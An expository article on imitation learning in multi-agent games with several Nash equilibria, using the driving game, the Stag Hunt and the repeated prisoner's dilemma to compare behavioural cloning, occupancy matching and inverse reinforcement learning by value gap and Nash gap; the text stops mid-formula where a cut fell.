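# Imitation learning in games with several Nash equilibria

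## Games, equilibria and learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from demonstrations, which are records of experts acting. Nobody has to specify the experts' goal. Much of the theory concerns a single expert with a fixed task. But many of the settings where people would like to use imitation, such as road traffic, contain several agents whose results depend on one another, so a copied action can be right or wrong depending on what the other agents do. For example, a driver who learns from a record of cars that keep left will also keep left, so the record is useless or even harmful to someone about to join traffic that keeps right.

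In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) warned that self-driving cars trained together in simulation may learn to avoid each other but still drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they enter. In their traffic game, ten simulated agents crossed a small grid to reach their goals, and separate training runs settled on different sides of the road. The agents scored well with the partners they had trained with and worse with partners from a run that had settled on the other side. The London company Wayve took its driving model from Britain to American streets. According to UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025), the company credits the adaptation to 500 hours of US driving data, which recorded the kind of traffic its cars would join.

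A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. A game can have several equilibria. When drivers choose a side of the road, for example, everyone keeping left is one equilibrium and everyone keeping right is another. Researchers who study imitation in games usually assume that the recorded players are at an equilibrium and call them experts for that reason, although some equilibria are poor for every player.

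### Two small games

In the driving game, two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each chooses Left or Right without knowing the other's choice. Both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not.

| | Driver 2: Left | Driver 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1: Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophy paper, traces this table to David Lewis, who in 1969 analysed conventions as arbitrary solutions to coordination problems. Lewis's conventions correspond to the game's two pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomises), where both drivers choose Left or both choose Right. A driver who switches alone from either equilibrium reduces their payoff from 1 to 0. The mismatched pairs are not equilibria, because either driver could gain 1 by switching.

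A third equilibrium is mixed. Suppose driver 2 chooses Left with probability $q$. Driver 1 then expects a payoff of $q$ from Left and $1-q$ from Right, and will only randomise if these are equal, which requires $q = 1/2$. The same reasoning applies to driver 2. So both choose Left with probability 1/2, they match half the time, and each expects a payoff of 0.5. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, although both would prefer either pure equilibrium. There is no fourth equilibrium. If $q$ is above 1/2, driver 1's only best choice is Left, and driver 2's only best reply is also Left, which gives one of the pure equilibria. If $q$ is below 1/2, the same argument leads both to choose Right.

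The Stag Hunt adds a difference in quality between the equilibria. Two hunters each choose to go after a stag or a hare.

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Again the matching pairs are the pure equilibria, but (Stag, Stag) gives each hunter three times the payoff of (Hare, Hare). Neither hunter gains by switching from (Hare, Hare) alone, since a lone stag hunter gets 0. For the mixed equilibrium, let the other hunter choose Stag with probability $p$. The expected payoff is then $3p$ for Stag and $1-p$ for Hare. These are equal at $p = 1/4$, where each hunter expects 0.75. The hunters choose the better quarry less often because each hunter's probabilities have to make the *other* hunter indifferent, and a 1/4 chance of company is enough to make Stag as good a choice as Hare.

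The more common payoff table, printed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), gives a lone hare hunter 1, so Hare is safe whatever the partner does. With the payoffs above, a lone hare hunter gets nothing, so caution is no reason to prefer Hare. Against a partner who tosses a coin, Stag has an expected payoff of 1.5 and Hare 0.5.

In all six equilibria, players who randomise do so independently. Robert Aumann dropped that requirement in 1974 with the *correlated equilibrium*. A mediator draws a joint action at random and privately tells each player only that player's part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. One example is a coin toss that sends both drivers left or both right, which gives each driver a payoff of 1. Each driver still goes left half the time, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where the payoff is only 0.5.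 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two diners want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. If they meet, the one at their favourite restaurant gets 2 and the other gets 1. Each diner gets 2/3 on average by randomising independently at the mixed equilibrium, and 3/2 if they follow a shared coin toss.

### Games over many steps

Driving is of course more than one choice. A *Markov game* extends the payoff table to a sequence of steps. In the notation of Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, a game with $n$ players is a list

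$$G = (\mathcal S, \mathcal A, P, \{r_i\}_{i=1}^n, \nu_0, \gamma).$$

Play starts in a state drawn from $\nu_0$. At each step, all players see the current state $s \in \mathcal S$ and act at the same time. Their joint action $a \in \mathcal A$ gives player $i$ the payoff $r_i(s,a)$ and moves the game to a new state drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ multiplies a payoff that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. The effective horizon is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. Some papers use a fixed number of steps $H$ instead. The two small games above are Markov games with one state and $\gamma = 0$.

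A *policy* $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that player $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. When players randomise independently, their joint policy is the product

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^n \pi_i(a_i \mid s),$$

and its worth to player $i$ is the expected discounted sum of payoffs, $V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$. A *best response* is a policy that does as well as possible against them:

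$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}.$$

There may be several best responses, but they all have the same value. A product policy is a *Nash equilibrium* when every player's part is a best response to the rest:

$$\pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This definition counts only the value from the start of the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich use a stricter one that requires each policy to be a best response from every state, including states that equilibrium play does not reach.

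For correlated equilibria the mediator becomes a rule $\sigma$ that recommends a joint action in each state. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, have in mind something like a navigation app that suggests a route to each of many drivers without knowing what the drivers want. A player's way of disobeying is a function $\phi_i$ from the state and the recommended action to the action the player actually takes. The rule $\sigma$ is a correlated equilibrium when

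$$V_i^{\phi_i \circ \sigma} \le V_i^{\sigma} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i \circ \sigma$ means that player $i$ applies $\phi_i$ and everyone else obeys. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, so the correlated equilibria form the larger set.

### From demonstrations to a policy

The learner starts with trajectories, which are sequences of states and joint actions produced by the experts' joint policy $\pi^E$. The trajectories contain no payoffs. The learner can then obtain a policy in three ways.

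*Behavioural cloning* treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the action as the label. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, write it as maximum likelihood: choose the policies that make the recorded trajectories most probable. When the states are few enough to list, the answer is a matter of counting,

$$\hat\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a_i)}{N(s)},$$

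where $N(s)$ is how often state $s$ appears in the data and $N(s,a_i)$ how often player $i$ took action $a_i$ there. If a state occurs 40 times and the player turned left in 30 of them, the cloned policy turns left with probability 0.75. In states with no data Freihaut and colleagues let the policy choose uniformly, which is a placeholder and carries no information about the experts. Cloning needs the records and nothing else, and it returns one policy per player.

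The second route looks at where play goes as well as at what players do. The *occupancy measure* of a joint policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state, or each state and joint action:

$$\mu_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s), \qquad \rho_\pi(s,a) = \mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Matching means searching for a joint policy $\pi$ that brings $\rho_\pi$ close to $\rho_{\pi^E}$. A player's value is an average of payoffs weighted by $\rho_\pi$, so two joint policies with equal occupancy measures give every player the same value, whatever the payoff functions are. The learner therefore does not need to know the payoffs, but it does need the environment, or a simulator of it, to observe which states a candidate policy reaches. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare the occupancy measures using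 one classifier per player. Each classifier learns to separate the player's recorded behaviour from what the current policy produces, and reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards behaviour that the classifier scores as recorded. The method again outputs one policy per player.

With unlimited data, cloning and occupancy matching agree on the states the experts visit, because policies with equal state-action occupancy measures must have the same action probabilities in every visited state, as Bergerault and colleagues prove in *Matching Multiple Experts*. But cloning measures a policy's errors only in the experts' states, while matching also penalises the policy for drifting away from those states.

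*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a detour through the payoffs. It first looks for payoff functions that would make the recorded behaviour an equilibrium, that is, for a member of the set

$$\left\{\, r \;:\; \pi_i^E \in \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}^E) \text{ under } r, \text{ for every } i \,\right\}.$$

This approach takes the records and the transition rule $P$ or a simulator as inputs. It first infers the agents' payoff functions, then solves the resulting game and returns an equilibrium as the learned joint policy. The payoff functions are useful in themselves because they can help predict what the same agents will do when circumstances change, whereas a cloned policy is tied to the circumstances of the recording. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, give the example of a wildlife agency trying to infer what poachers want so that it can plan better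 patrols. They judge inferred payoffs by whether a patrol that is optimal under them is close to optimal under the true ones. The solving stage is an ordinary optimisation problem with a single agent, but with several agents it requires computing an equilibrium, and the solver has to choose one if there are several.

### Value gap and Nash gap

How good is the joint policy that comes out? The traditional measure, carried over from single-agent work, compares payoffs. The *value gap* is the largest shortfall that any player suffers when everyone uses the learned policy $\pi$ in place of the experts':

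$$\mathrm{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i \left( V_i^{\pi^E} - V_i^{\pi} \right).$$

It can be negative, if the learned policy happens to be better for everyone. The *Nash gap*, which some papers call exploitability, ignores the experts and asks how much a player could gain by deviating alone from the learned policy:

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i \left( \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} \right).$$

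The most any player could gain by deviating is never negative, and for a product policy it is zero exactly when the policy is a Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and colleagues, who study two-player zero-sum games, add the two players' possible gains instead of taking the larger, which at most doubles the figure. Tang and colleagues subtract the experts' own incentive to deviate, which is zero when the experts are exactly at equilibrium.

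Evaluating a learned policy in a game requires both measures. A policy can give every player as high a payoff as the experts received and still leave someone a reason to deviate, or it can be an exact equilibrium with lower payoffs than the experts' equilibrium. The two small games give examples of both cases.

| Game | Experts | Learned joint policy | Value gap | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
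| Driving | both toss a coin | one always Left, the other tosses a coin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | both Stag | both Hare | 2 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | both Stag | one Stag, one Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Driving | both Left | both Right | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both drivers still match half the time, so neither is worse off than before, but the driver who tosses the coin could raise their payoff from 0.5 to 1 by always choosing Left. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) likewise finds that, in games that treat a very large crowd of players as a single distribution, an agent can collect high payoffs and remain far from any Nash equilibrium.

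The value gap is easier to control than the Nash gap. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and let $\epsilon_\rho$ be the total difference between the learned and the expert occupancy measures, summed over states and joint actions. Since values are averages over those measures, the value gap is at most $\epsilon_\rho/(1-\gamma)$. For cloning, let $\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ be the average difference in action probabilities at the experts' states, for the worst-fitted player. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault and colleagues bound the value gap by $n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $n$ is the number of players. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is squared because one wrong action can carry play into unfamiliar states, where the losses continue. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the matching error is multiplied by 100 and the cloning error by $10{,}000\,n$, so the cloning guarantee means little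 unless the fit is very close. Both bounds still shrink to zero with the error, but no bound of that kind holds for the Nash gap in general.

The Nash gap came into imitation learning later. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) credits Waugh and colleagues with first using it as a target, for one-shot games, and Tang and colleagues with extending it to Markov games with any number of players. A small Nash gap is a useful guarantee when the other players will keep to the learned policy, and it makes the policy a sensible starting point for further training towards an equilibrium. But as Bergerault and colleagues point out in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, the Nash gap holds the other players fixed, so it doesn't account for how they would react to a change.

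The last row of the table describes the driver who learned from the wrong traffic. Both gaps are zero because both are computed with all the players following the learned joint policy, and two drivers who both keep right pass each other safely. A newcomer who plays a learned policy among the experts instead earns $V_i^{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^E}$, which is 0 for a driver who keeps right among drivers who keep left, while the experts earn 1. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two equilibria *incompatible* when one player's policy from the first and the others' policies from the second do not form an equilibrium. Left and Right are incompatible, as are Stag and Hare.

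## Why several equilibria leave no single answer

A problem with one decision-maker can also have several right answers, but there this causes no trouble. Suppose a lone traveller can get home by either of two equally short roads. Both choices have the same value, since an optimal policy is defined as one that reaches the highest value available, and tossing a coin between the roads is optimal too. More generally, a policy that is optimal from every state puts probability only on actions that lead to the highest value, so averaging two such policies state by state gives a third. The set of these policies is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains every average of its members.

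A learner who has correctly inferred what the traveller wants can therefore return any optimal policy without loss. If only one is needed, a tie-breaking rule will pick it. Song and colleagues point out that choosing the most random optimal policy, as measured by entropy, gives a single answer because the set of optimal policies is convex and entropy is concave.

The value gap and the Nash gap also coincide when there is one agent and the expert is optimal. Tang and colleagues prove a slightly more general version. An agent's best deviation is always the optimal policy $\pi^*$, whatever policy the agent has now, so its value cancels when the expert's incentive to deviate is subtracted from the learner's:

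$$\left(V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi}\right) - \left(V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi^E}\right) = V^{\pi^E} - V^{\pi}.$$

In a game, the best a player can do depends on what the others are doing. The others behave differently under $\pi$ and $\pi^E$, so the player's best achievable values in the two cases do not cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

### What changes with several players

Equilibria of the same game can differ in value, as (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) do. Freihaut and Ramponi, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the first fundamental difference between inferring one agent's payoffs and inferring several agents'. They therefore judge learned policies by the Nash gap instead of by value. That choice is reasonable, but (Hare, Hare) and (Stag, Stag) score equally well by that measure.

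Averages fail as well. Let both hunters independently choose Stag with probability $p$, which is the player-by-player average of the two pure equilibria with weight $p$ on (Stag, Stag). Each hunter then earns $3p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If $p$ is at least 1/4, the best reply is Stag, which pays $3p$, so the Nash gap is

$$3p - 3p^2 - (1-p)^2 = (4p-1)(1-p).$$

This is zero only at $p = 1/4$, the mixed equilibrium, and at $p = 1$. Below $1/4$ the best reply is Hare, and the gap is $p(1-4p)$, which is zero only at $p = 0$ and $p = 1/4$. An even average has a Nash gap of 0.5 and gives each hunter a payoff of 1, no more than (Hare, Hare). In the driving game, an even average of Left and Right is an equilibrium, but the worst of the three. Any other weighting gives both drivers a reason to deviate.

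The problem comes from averaging each player's policy separately. If two drivers follow one shared coin toss, their choices still match every time, which is why correlated equilibria form a convex set. The set of Nash equilibria need not be convex, so the single-agent tie-break no longer guarantees one answer, and Song and colleagues have to assume that the equilibrium is unique.

Finally, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together, as when one driver keeps left and the other keeps right. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) called equilibria *interchangeable* if replacing a player's strategy in one equilibrium with that player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. He called a game "solvable" only if its equilibria have this property. One of the paper's examples of an unsolvable game has the same structure as the driving game, with a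 payoff of 1 for a match and −10 for a mismatch.

In another of Nash's unsolvable examples, the two pure equilibria give the players payoffs of 1 and 2, or 2 and 1. Nash remarked that in empirical tests people tended towards the first. This may be because a player who aims for the first equilibrium loses 1 if the other player aims for the second, while a player who aims for the second loses 4 if the other aims for the first. So people may well settle on one equilibrium, but they need some consideration beyond the equilibrium condition to choose it.

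A game can even have infinitely many equilibria. In the Lemonade Stand Game, an example given by Brown and Sandholm (2019), each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are at equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, and rotating the arrangement gives another equilibrium. If each player independently computes one of these arrangements and takes a place in it, the players are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

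### Knowing the payoffs is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the players' payoffs and then solves the game. Suppose the demonstrations show (Stag, Stag) and the learner recovers the payoff table exactly. This is a favorable assumption, because many payoff functions are consistent with the same equilibrium. The solver may still return (Hare, Hare), which is also an equilibrium, so the Nash gap is 0 but the value gap is 2. If the hunters face the same choice at every step, the value gap is $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

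Both stages worked correctly here, but the payoff table is the same whichever equilibrium the hunters were playing. Demonstrations of (Stag, Stag) and of (Hare, Hare) would therefore give the solver identical input, and a deterministic solver must return the wrong equilibrium for at least one of them. More data and better inference cannot change this, because the information about which equilibrium the experts chose is lost between the two stages.

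The equilibrium returned then depends on how the solver works. In one simple procedure, the hunters take turns choosing the best reply to each other's current policy. This ends at (Stag, Stag) if the first hunter to reply faces a partner who chooses Stag with probability above 1/4, and at (Hare, Hare) if that probability is below 1/4. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that, in a larger version of the Stag Hunt, agents trained only against one another were very unlikely to learn some of the conventions the researchers wanted them to join.

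The number of candidate equilibria also grows quickly with the size of the game. Suppose drivers meet and play the driving game at each of ten junctions in a road network, and their choices don't affect which junctions they reach. Each junction can have its own convention, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ pure equilibria, all with the same value, but only one agrees with the demonstrations at every junction. One remedy is to use the demonstrations again when solving the game and look for the equilibrium that makes them most probable, but searching through all the equilibria is impractical in complex games.

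### The exception: two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, and the properties of the single-agent case return. Let $u(x,y)$ be player 1's payoff when player 1 uses strategy $x$ and player 2 uses $y$, so that player 2 gets $-u(x,y)$. Suppose $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(x_1,y_1) \;\ge\; u(x_2,y_1) \;\ge\; u(x_2,y_2) \;\ge\; u(x_1,y_2) \;\ge\; u(x_1,y_1).$$

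Each step holds because neither player gains by switching alone. Player 1 does not gain by leaving $x_1$ when player 2 plays $y_1$, which gives the first inequality. Player 2 does not gain by leaving $y_2$ when player 1 plays $x_2$, which gives the second. The other two follow in the same way with the equilibria exchanged. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms equal one value $v$. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) uses a similar exchange of strategies to show that all equilibria have the same value.

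The swapped pair $(x_1,y_2)$ is also an equilibrium. Against $y_2$, player 1 can get at most $u(x_2,y_2) = v$, and gets $v$ by playing $x_1$. Against $x_1$, player 2 cannot hold player 1 below $u(x_1,y_1) = v$, and holds player 1 to $v$ by playing $y_2$. The argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of the strategies, so it also covers Markov games, where the strategies are whole policies and $u$ is player 1's value.

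In matching pennies, for example, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If either player can also pass, which makes the payoff 0, a strategy is optimal whenever it makes heads and tails equally likely, however often it passes. The game then has infinitely many equilibria, and combining player 1's strategy from one with player 2's strategy from another gives an equilibrium too. Averages of a player's optimal strategies are also optimal. Raghavan explains in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that linear inequalities determine each player's optimal strategies in a zero-sum game given by a payoff table, so those strategies form a convex set.

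This largely explains why self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, has done so well in games such as Go. If self-play converges to an equilibrium, it doesn't matter which one. Brown and Sandholm add that a player using an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average against any opponent, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players alternate sides.

Both conditions, two players and a zero sum, are needed. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues study networks of players in which each pair of neighbours plays a two-player game and all the payoffs add up to zero. In one example, three players each choose heads or tails and play matching pennies with both of the others. All heads and all tails are both equilibria. But if the first player switches to tails and the others stay with heads, the third player gets −2 and could get 2 by switching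 too. In another three-player example, the players get −1, 0 and 1 at one equilibrium and 0 each at another.

The zero-sum property guarantees little with three players. Suppose the driving game had a passive third player who lost whatever the drivers gained. The payoffs would sum to zero, but the drivers would still have to agree on a side of the road. Brown and Sandholm use a dummy player like this to show that finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one in a two-player game with arbitrary payoffs. For six-player poker, they dropped equilibrium as the goal and judged Pluribus by whether it beat elite professionals, which it did.

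Imitation is also safer when the experts' policies are *dominant*, meaning that each is a best response to anything the others might do. Each player's policy is then right whichever equilibrium the others have chosen. Bergerault and colleagues show that in this case the Nash gap of cloned policies does have a bound, which is only twice their bound on the value gap. But the driving game and the Stag Hunt have no dominant strategies, and neither do coordination problems in general.

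### Three uses of a learned policy

How much harm it does to learn the wrong equilibrium depends on how the learned policy will be used. The policy may replace the whole group of experts, as when one automated system controls all of a city's traffic. It may act as one player among the existing experts, as a single self-driving car does on today's roads. Or it may face players who know the policy and will exploit it, by departing from it or playing against it, whenever they benefit from doing so.

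The table shows the loss when the learner settles on the wrong equilibrium (first two columns of figures) and when it averages the two pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt evenly (last column).

| Use | What the figure measures | Experts Left, learned Right | Experts Stag, learned Hare | Experts Stag, learned even average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole group | each player's shortfall against the experts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
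| One seat among the experts | the newcomer's shortfall against the expert it replaces | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Facing others who will exploit it | the most a player gains by deviating alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When learned policies replace a whole group, the danger is that they form an equilibrium with a lower value. Choosing the other side of the road does no harm, because all the drivers change together. This assumes that one learner supplies all the policies. If two manufacturers each solve the driving game separately, one may get Left and the other Right, and their cars will collide even though no human drivers remain.

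Picking the wrong equilibrium does the most damage when a newcomer takes one seat among existing players. Keeping left and keeping right have equal values as equilibria, but a driver who keeps right where everyone else keeps left still does badly, and the expert who meets this driver gets 0. A stag hunter whose new partner goes after hares also gets 0. The newcomer needs a best response to the people actually there, so an equilibrium is useful only if it is the one they are playing.

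Tang and colleagues contrast drivers who obey a routing app with a busy driver who ignores it when it recommends a long route. Any exact equilibrium prevents this kind of exploitation because it removes the incentive to ignore the app, but a blend of equilibria does create an incentive. Outside two-player zero-sum games, a Nash gap of 0 means that a lone deviator gains nothing, but the deviator may still hurt everyone else. For example, a driver who keeps left gets a payoff of 0 if the other driver keeps right out of spite.

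### Does copying the whole group avoid the problem?

A natural objection is that the number of equilibria shouldn't matter if the learner clones every player and the copies replace the whole group. The learner then doesn't have to infer payoffs or solve a game, and the demonstrations already show which equilibrium the experts chose.

Copying the experts works well in the Stag Hunt. Suppose the hunters in the data always choose Stag, but fitting error makes each cloned hunter choose Hare 1% of the time. The value gap is then about 0.06 and the Nash gap about 0.03. A solver that knows the payoffs exactly can do far worse, with a value gap of 2. In any game, if the experts visit every state, a policy that exactly matches their state-action occupancy measure is their own equilibrium, so its Nash gap is 0.

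The records must include actions for this to work, because the states alone may not identify the equilibrium. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game in which a learned policy visits every state exactly as often as the experts do but uses different joint actions to move between them. The experts average a reward of 2/3 per step and the learned policy averages −1, so its Nash gap is at least $\tfrac{5}{3}/(1-\gamma)$, or about 167 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

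The data must also come from one equilibrium. If half the recordings come from roads where people keep left and half from roads where they keep right, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two, cloning produces drivers who choose a side at random, with equal probability. The game must stay the same too, because predicting how the experts would behave under new rules requires knowing their payoffs, solving the new game and choosing among its equilibria.

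The last requirement is that the data cover every state that matters, and which states matter again depends on the use. If the copies are exact and everyone follows them, play never leaves the states that the experts visited, so those states are enough. They are also enough if an exact copy replaces just one of the experts. But a player who deviates can lead the others into states that the experts never reached. Freihaut and colleagues prove that, for a learner with only recorded data, the amount of data needed to learn an equilibrium must depend on how well the data cover such deviations. For example, a record of traffic in which everyone keeps left doesn't show how drivers react to a car coming towards them on the wrong side, so it doesn't determine how the cloned drivers would react.

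## States the experts never visit

Any joint policy that matches the experts' in the states they visited would have been equally likely to produce the recorded play, so collecting more data cannot distinguish between these policies. A player who deviates can move the game into states the experts never visited, and the experts often keep to their equilibrium because of what would happen there.

### A threat that nobody carries out

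In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so in a single round both defect.

Repetition changes this. Suppose the two play round after round with a discount factor of 0.9, and let the state record whether anyone has defected yet. The state is *intact* until the first defection and *broken* from then on. The experts cooperate in the intact state and defect in the broken one. If both keep to this policy, each earns $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. A player who defects gets 5 at once but at most 1 in every later round, because the other player now always defects:

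$$5 + \frac{0.9 \times 1}{1-0.9} = 14.$$

Neither player gains by deviating alone, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The threat of permanent defection keeps the players cooperating, so neither carries it out. The demonstrations therefore consist of one state and one joint action, repeated.

A clone of these experts learns to cooperate in the intact state. Its behavior in the broken state depends on how the learner fills in the missing entry.

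| What the clones do after a defection | Each earns if nobody deviates | A player who always defects earns | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect, as the experts would | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 20 |

All three policies reproduce the demonstrations perfectly and have a value gap of zero. Tabular cloning returns the random clone if it fills unseen states with uniform choices. A neural network trained only on cooperation may well learn the policy in the last row. That policy's Nash gap is $2/(1-\gamma)$, which grows to 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the random clone's gap stays at 2.

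More generally, let the clones defect with probability $d$ in the broken state. A permanent defector then earns $5 + 9(5-4d) = 50 - 36d$, which is no more than 30 if $d$ is at least 5/9. The clones' policy is therefore an equilibrium when $d$ is at least 5/9 and exploitable when $d$ is smaller, but the record is the same for every $d$. Random play, with $d = 1/2$, is not quite enough to deter a defector.

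A learner who knew the payoffs and knew that the experts were at an equilibrium could rule out values of $d$ below 5/9. If each policy also had to be a best response from every state, only $d = 1$ would remain, because defecting is always better once the state is broken. Behavioural cloning uses only the experts' actions, without the payoffs or the equilibrium assumption, so it cannot detect that a threat was needed.

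### Equal values, unequal incentives

Tang and colleagues were the first to prove, for Markov games, that a zero value gap can coexist with a Nash gap that grows in proportion to the horizon. Their explanation splits a deviator's gain into three parts. Written for product policies, with $\pi_i'$ as the deviation, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} ={}& \left(V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}^E}\right) \\
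&+ \left(V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}^E} - V_i^{\pi^E}\right) + \left(V_i^{\pi^E} - V_i^{\pi}\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first bracket is how much more the deviation earns against the clones than against the experts. The middle bracket is what the player would gain by deviating against the experts, which is never positive at an equilibrium. The last bracket is the player's ordinary loss of value from imitation. For the clones that always cooperate, the sum is $(50-14) + (14-30) + (30-30) = 20$. Cloning and occupancy matching can bring the last bracket to zero, but they do not constrain the first, because it depends on how the clones respond in states that the data do not cover.

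The proof, detailed in Tang and colleagues' workshop version, uses an $H$-step game in which two players always receive the same payoff. Each player has three actions, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. From the start, the joint action $(a_2,a_1)$ leads to a state $s_1$, and any other leads to a branch where the payoff is always 0. From $s_1$, $(a_2,a_1)$ leads to a branch where the payoff is 1 at each of the remaining $H-2$ steps. The experts play $(a_1,a_1)$ at the start, so they never reach $s_1$. If they did, they would play $(a_3,a_3)$, and player 1 cannot reach the branch with payoff 1 alone while player 2 plays $a_3$. The learned policy copies the experts everywhere except in $s_1$, where it plays $(a_1,a_1)$. Its occupancy measure is identical to the experts', but player 1 can now switch to $a_2$ at the start and in $s_1$ and receive a total payoff of $H-2$, or 98 in a 100-step game.

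This example proves the theorem but is less alarming than it looks, because the players share their payoffs and player 1's deviation makes both of them better off. The experts were at an equilibrium that paid nothing, and the clone's mistake lets the players leave it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the deviation harms the other player, who gets 0 in every round instead of 3 by continuing to cooperate with a permanent defector. The theorem's example also depends on the learner not knowing the transition rule. Freihaut and colleagues point out that a learner who knew the rule could choose $a_3$ in $s_1$, which returns play to familiar states whatever a lone deviator does, and the Nash gap would be zero.

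A zero Nash gap doesn't guarantee a zero value gap either, and (Hare, Hare) in the Stag Hunt is a counterexample. Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap is zero if, under *every* possible payoff function, the learned policy gives players no more incentive to deviate than the experts' policy does. Consider a payoff function that gives a player −1 for one joint action in one state and 0 otherwise. The player can always avoid the −1 by deviating, so the incentive to deviate is proportional to how often the policy plays that joint action in that state. Equal incentives under all such functions therefore mean equal occupancy measures, and so equal values.

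If the experts instead visit every state with frequency at least $\beta$, a clone's Nash gap is at most a constant times $\epsilon u H/\beta$, where $\epsilon$ is the cloning error and $u$ is the most that one joint action can change a player's expected return against the experts. Tang and colleagues prove this bound and construct a game that reaches the same rate. The bound is weak when the experts rarely visit some states, and $1/\beta$ can grow exponentially with the horizon. Occupancy matching has the same dependence on $\beta$, even though it lets the learner practise in the environment. By practising, the learner can find out which states a deviation leads to, but not what the experts would do there.

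### How much data cloning needs

The requirement that the experts visit every state is stricter than necessary, since some states are of no use to a deviator. Freihaut and colleagues replace it with a number that they call the *single policy deviation concentrability coefficient*. Take a player who best-responds to the clone, let that player face the real expert, and compare how often each state occurs with how often it occurs in the experts' own play. The coefficient adds the largest such ratio for each of the two players:

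$$
\begin{aligned}
C(\hat\pi) ={}& \max_{\pi_1 \in \mathrm{BR}_1(\hat\pi_2)}\, \max_s \frac{\mu_{\pi_1,\,\pi_2^E}(s)}{\mu_{\pi^E}(s)} \\
&+ \max_{\pi_2 \in \mathrm{BR}_2(\hat\pi_1)}\, \max_s \frac{\mu_{\pi_1^E,\,\pi_2}(s)}{\mu_{\pi^E}(s)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Each ratio is at least 1, and it is infinite if the deviator reaches a state that the experts never visit. For a two-player zero-sum game and $N$ recorded trajectories, cloned policies satisfy

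$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\hat\pi)\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|\,A_{\max}\,\log^2(2|\mathcal S|/\eta)}{N}}$$

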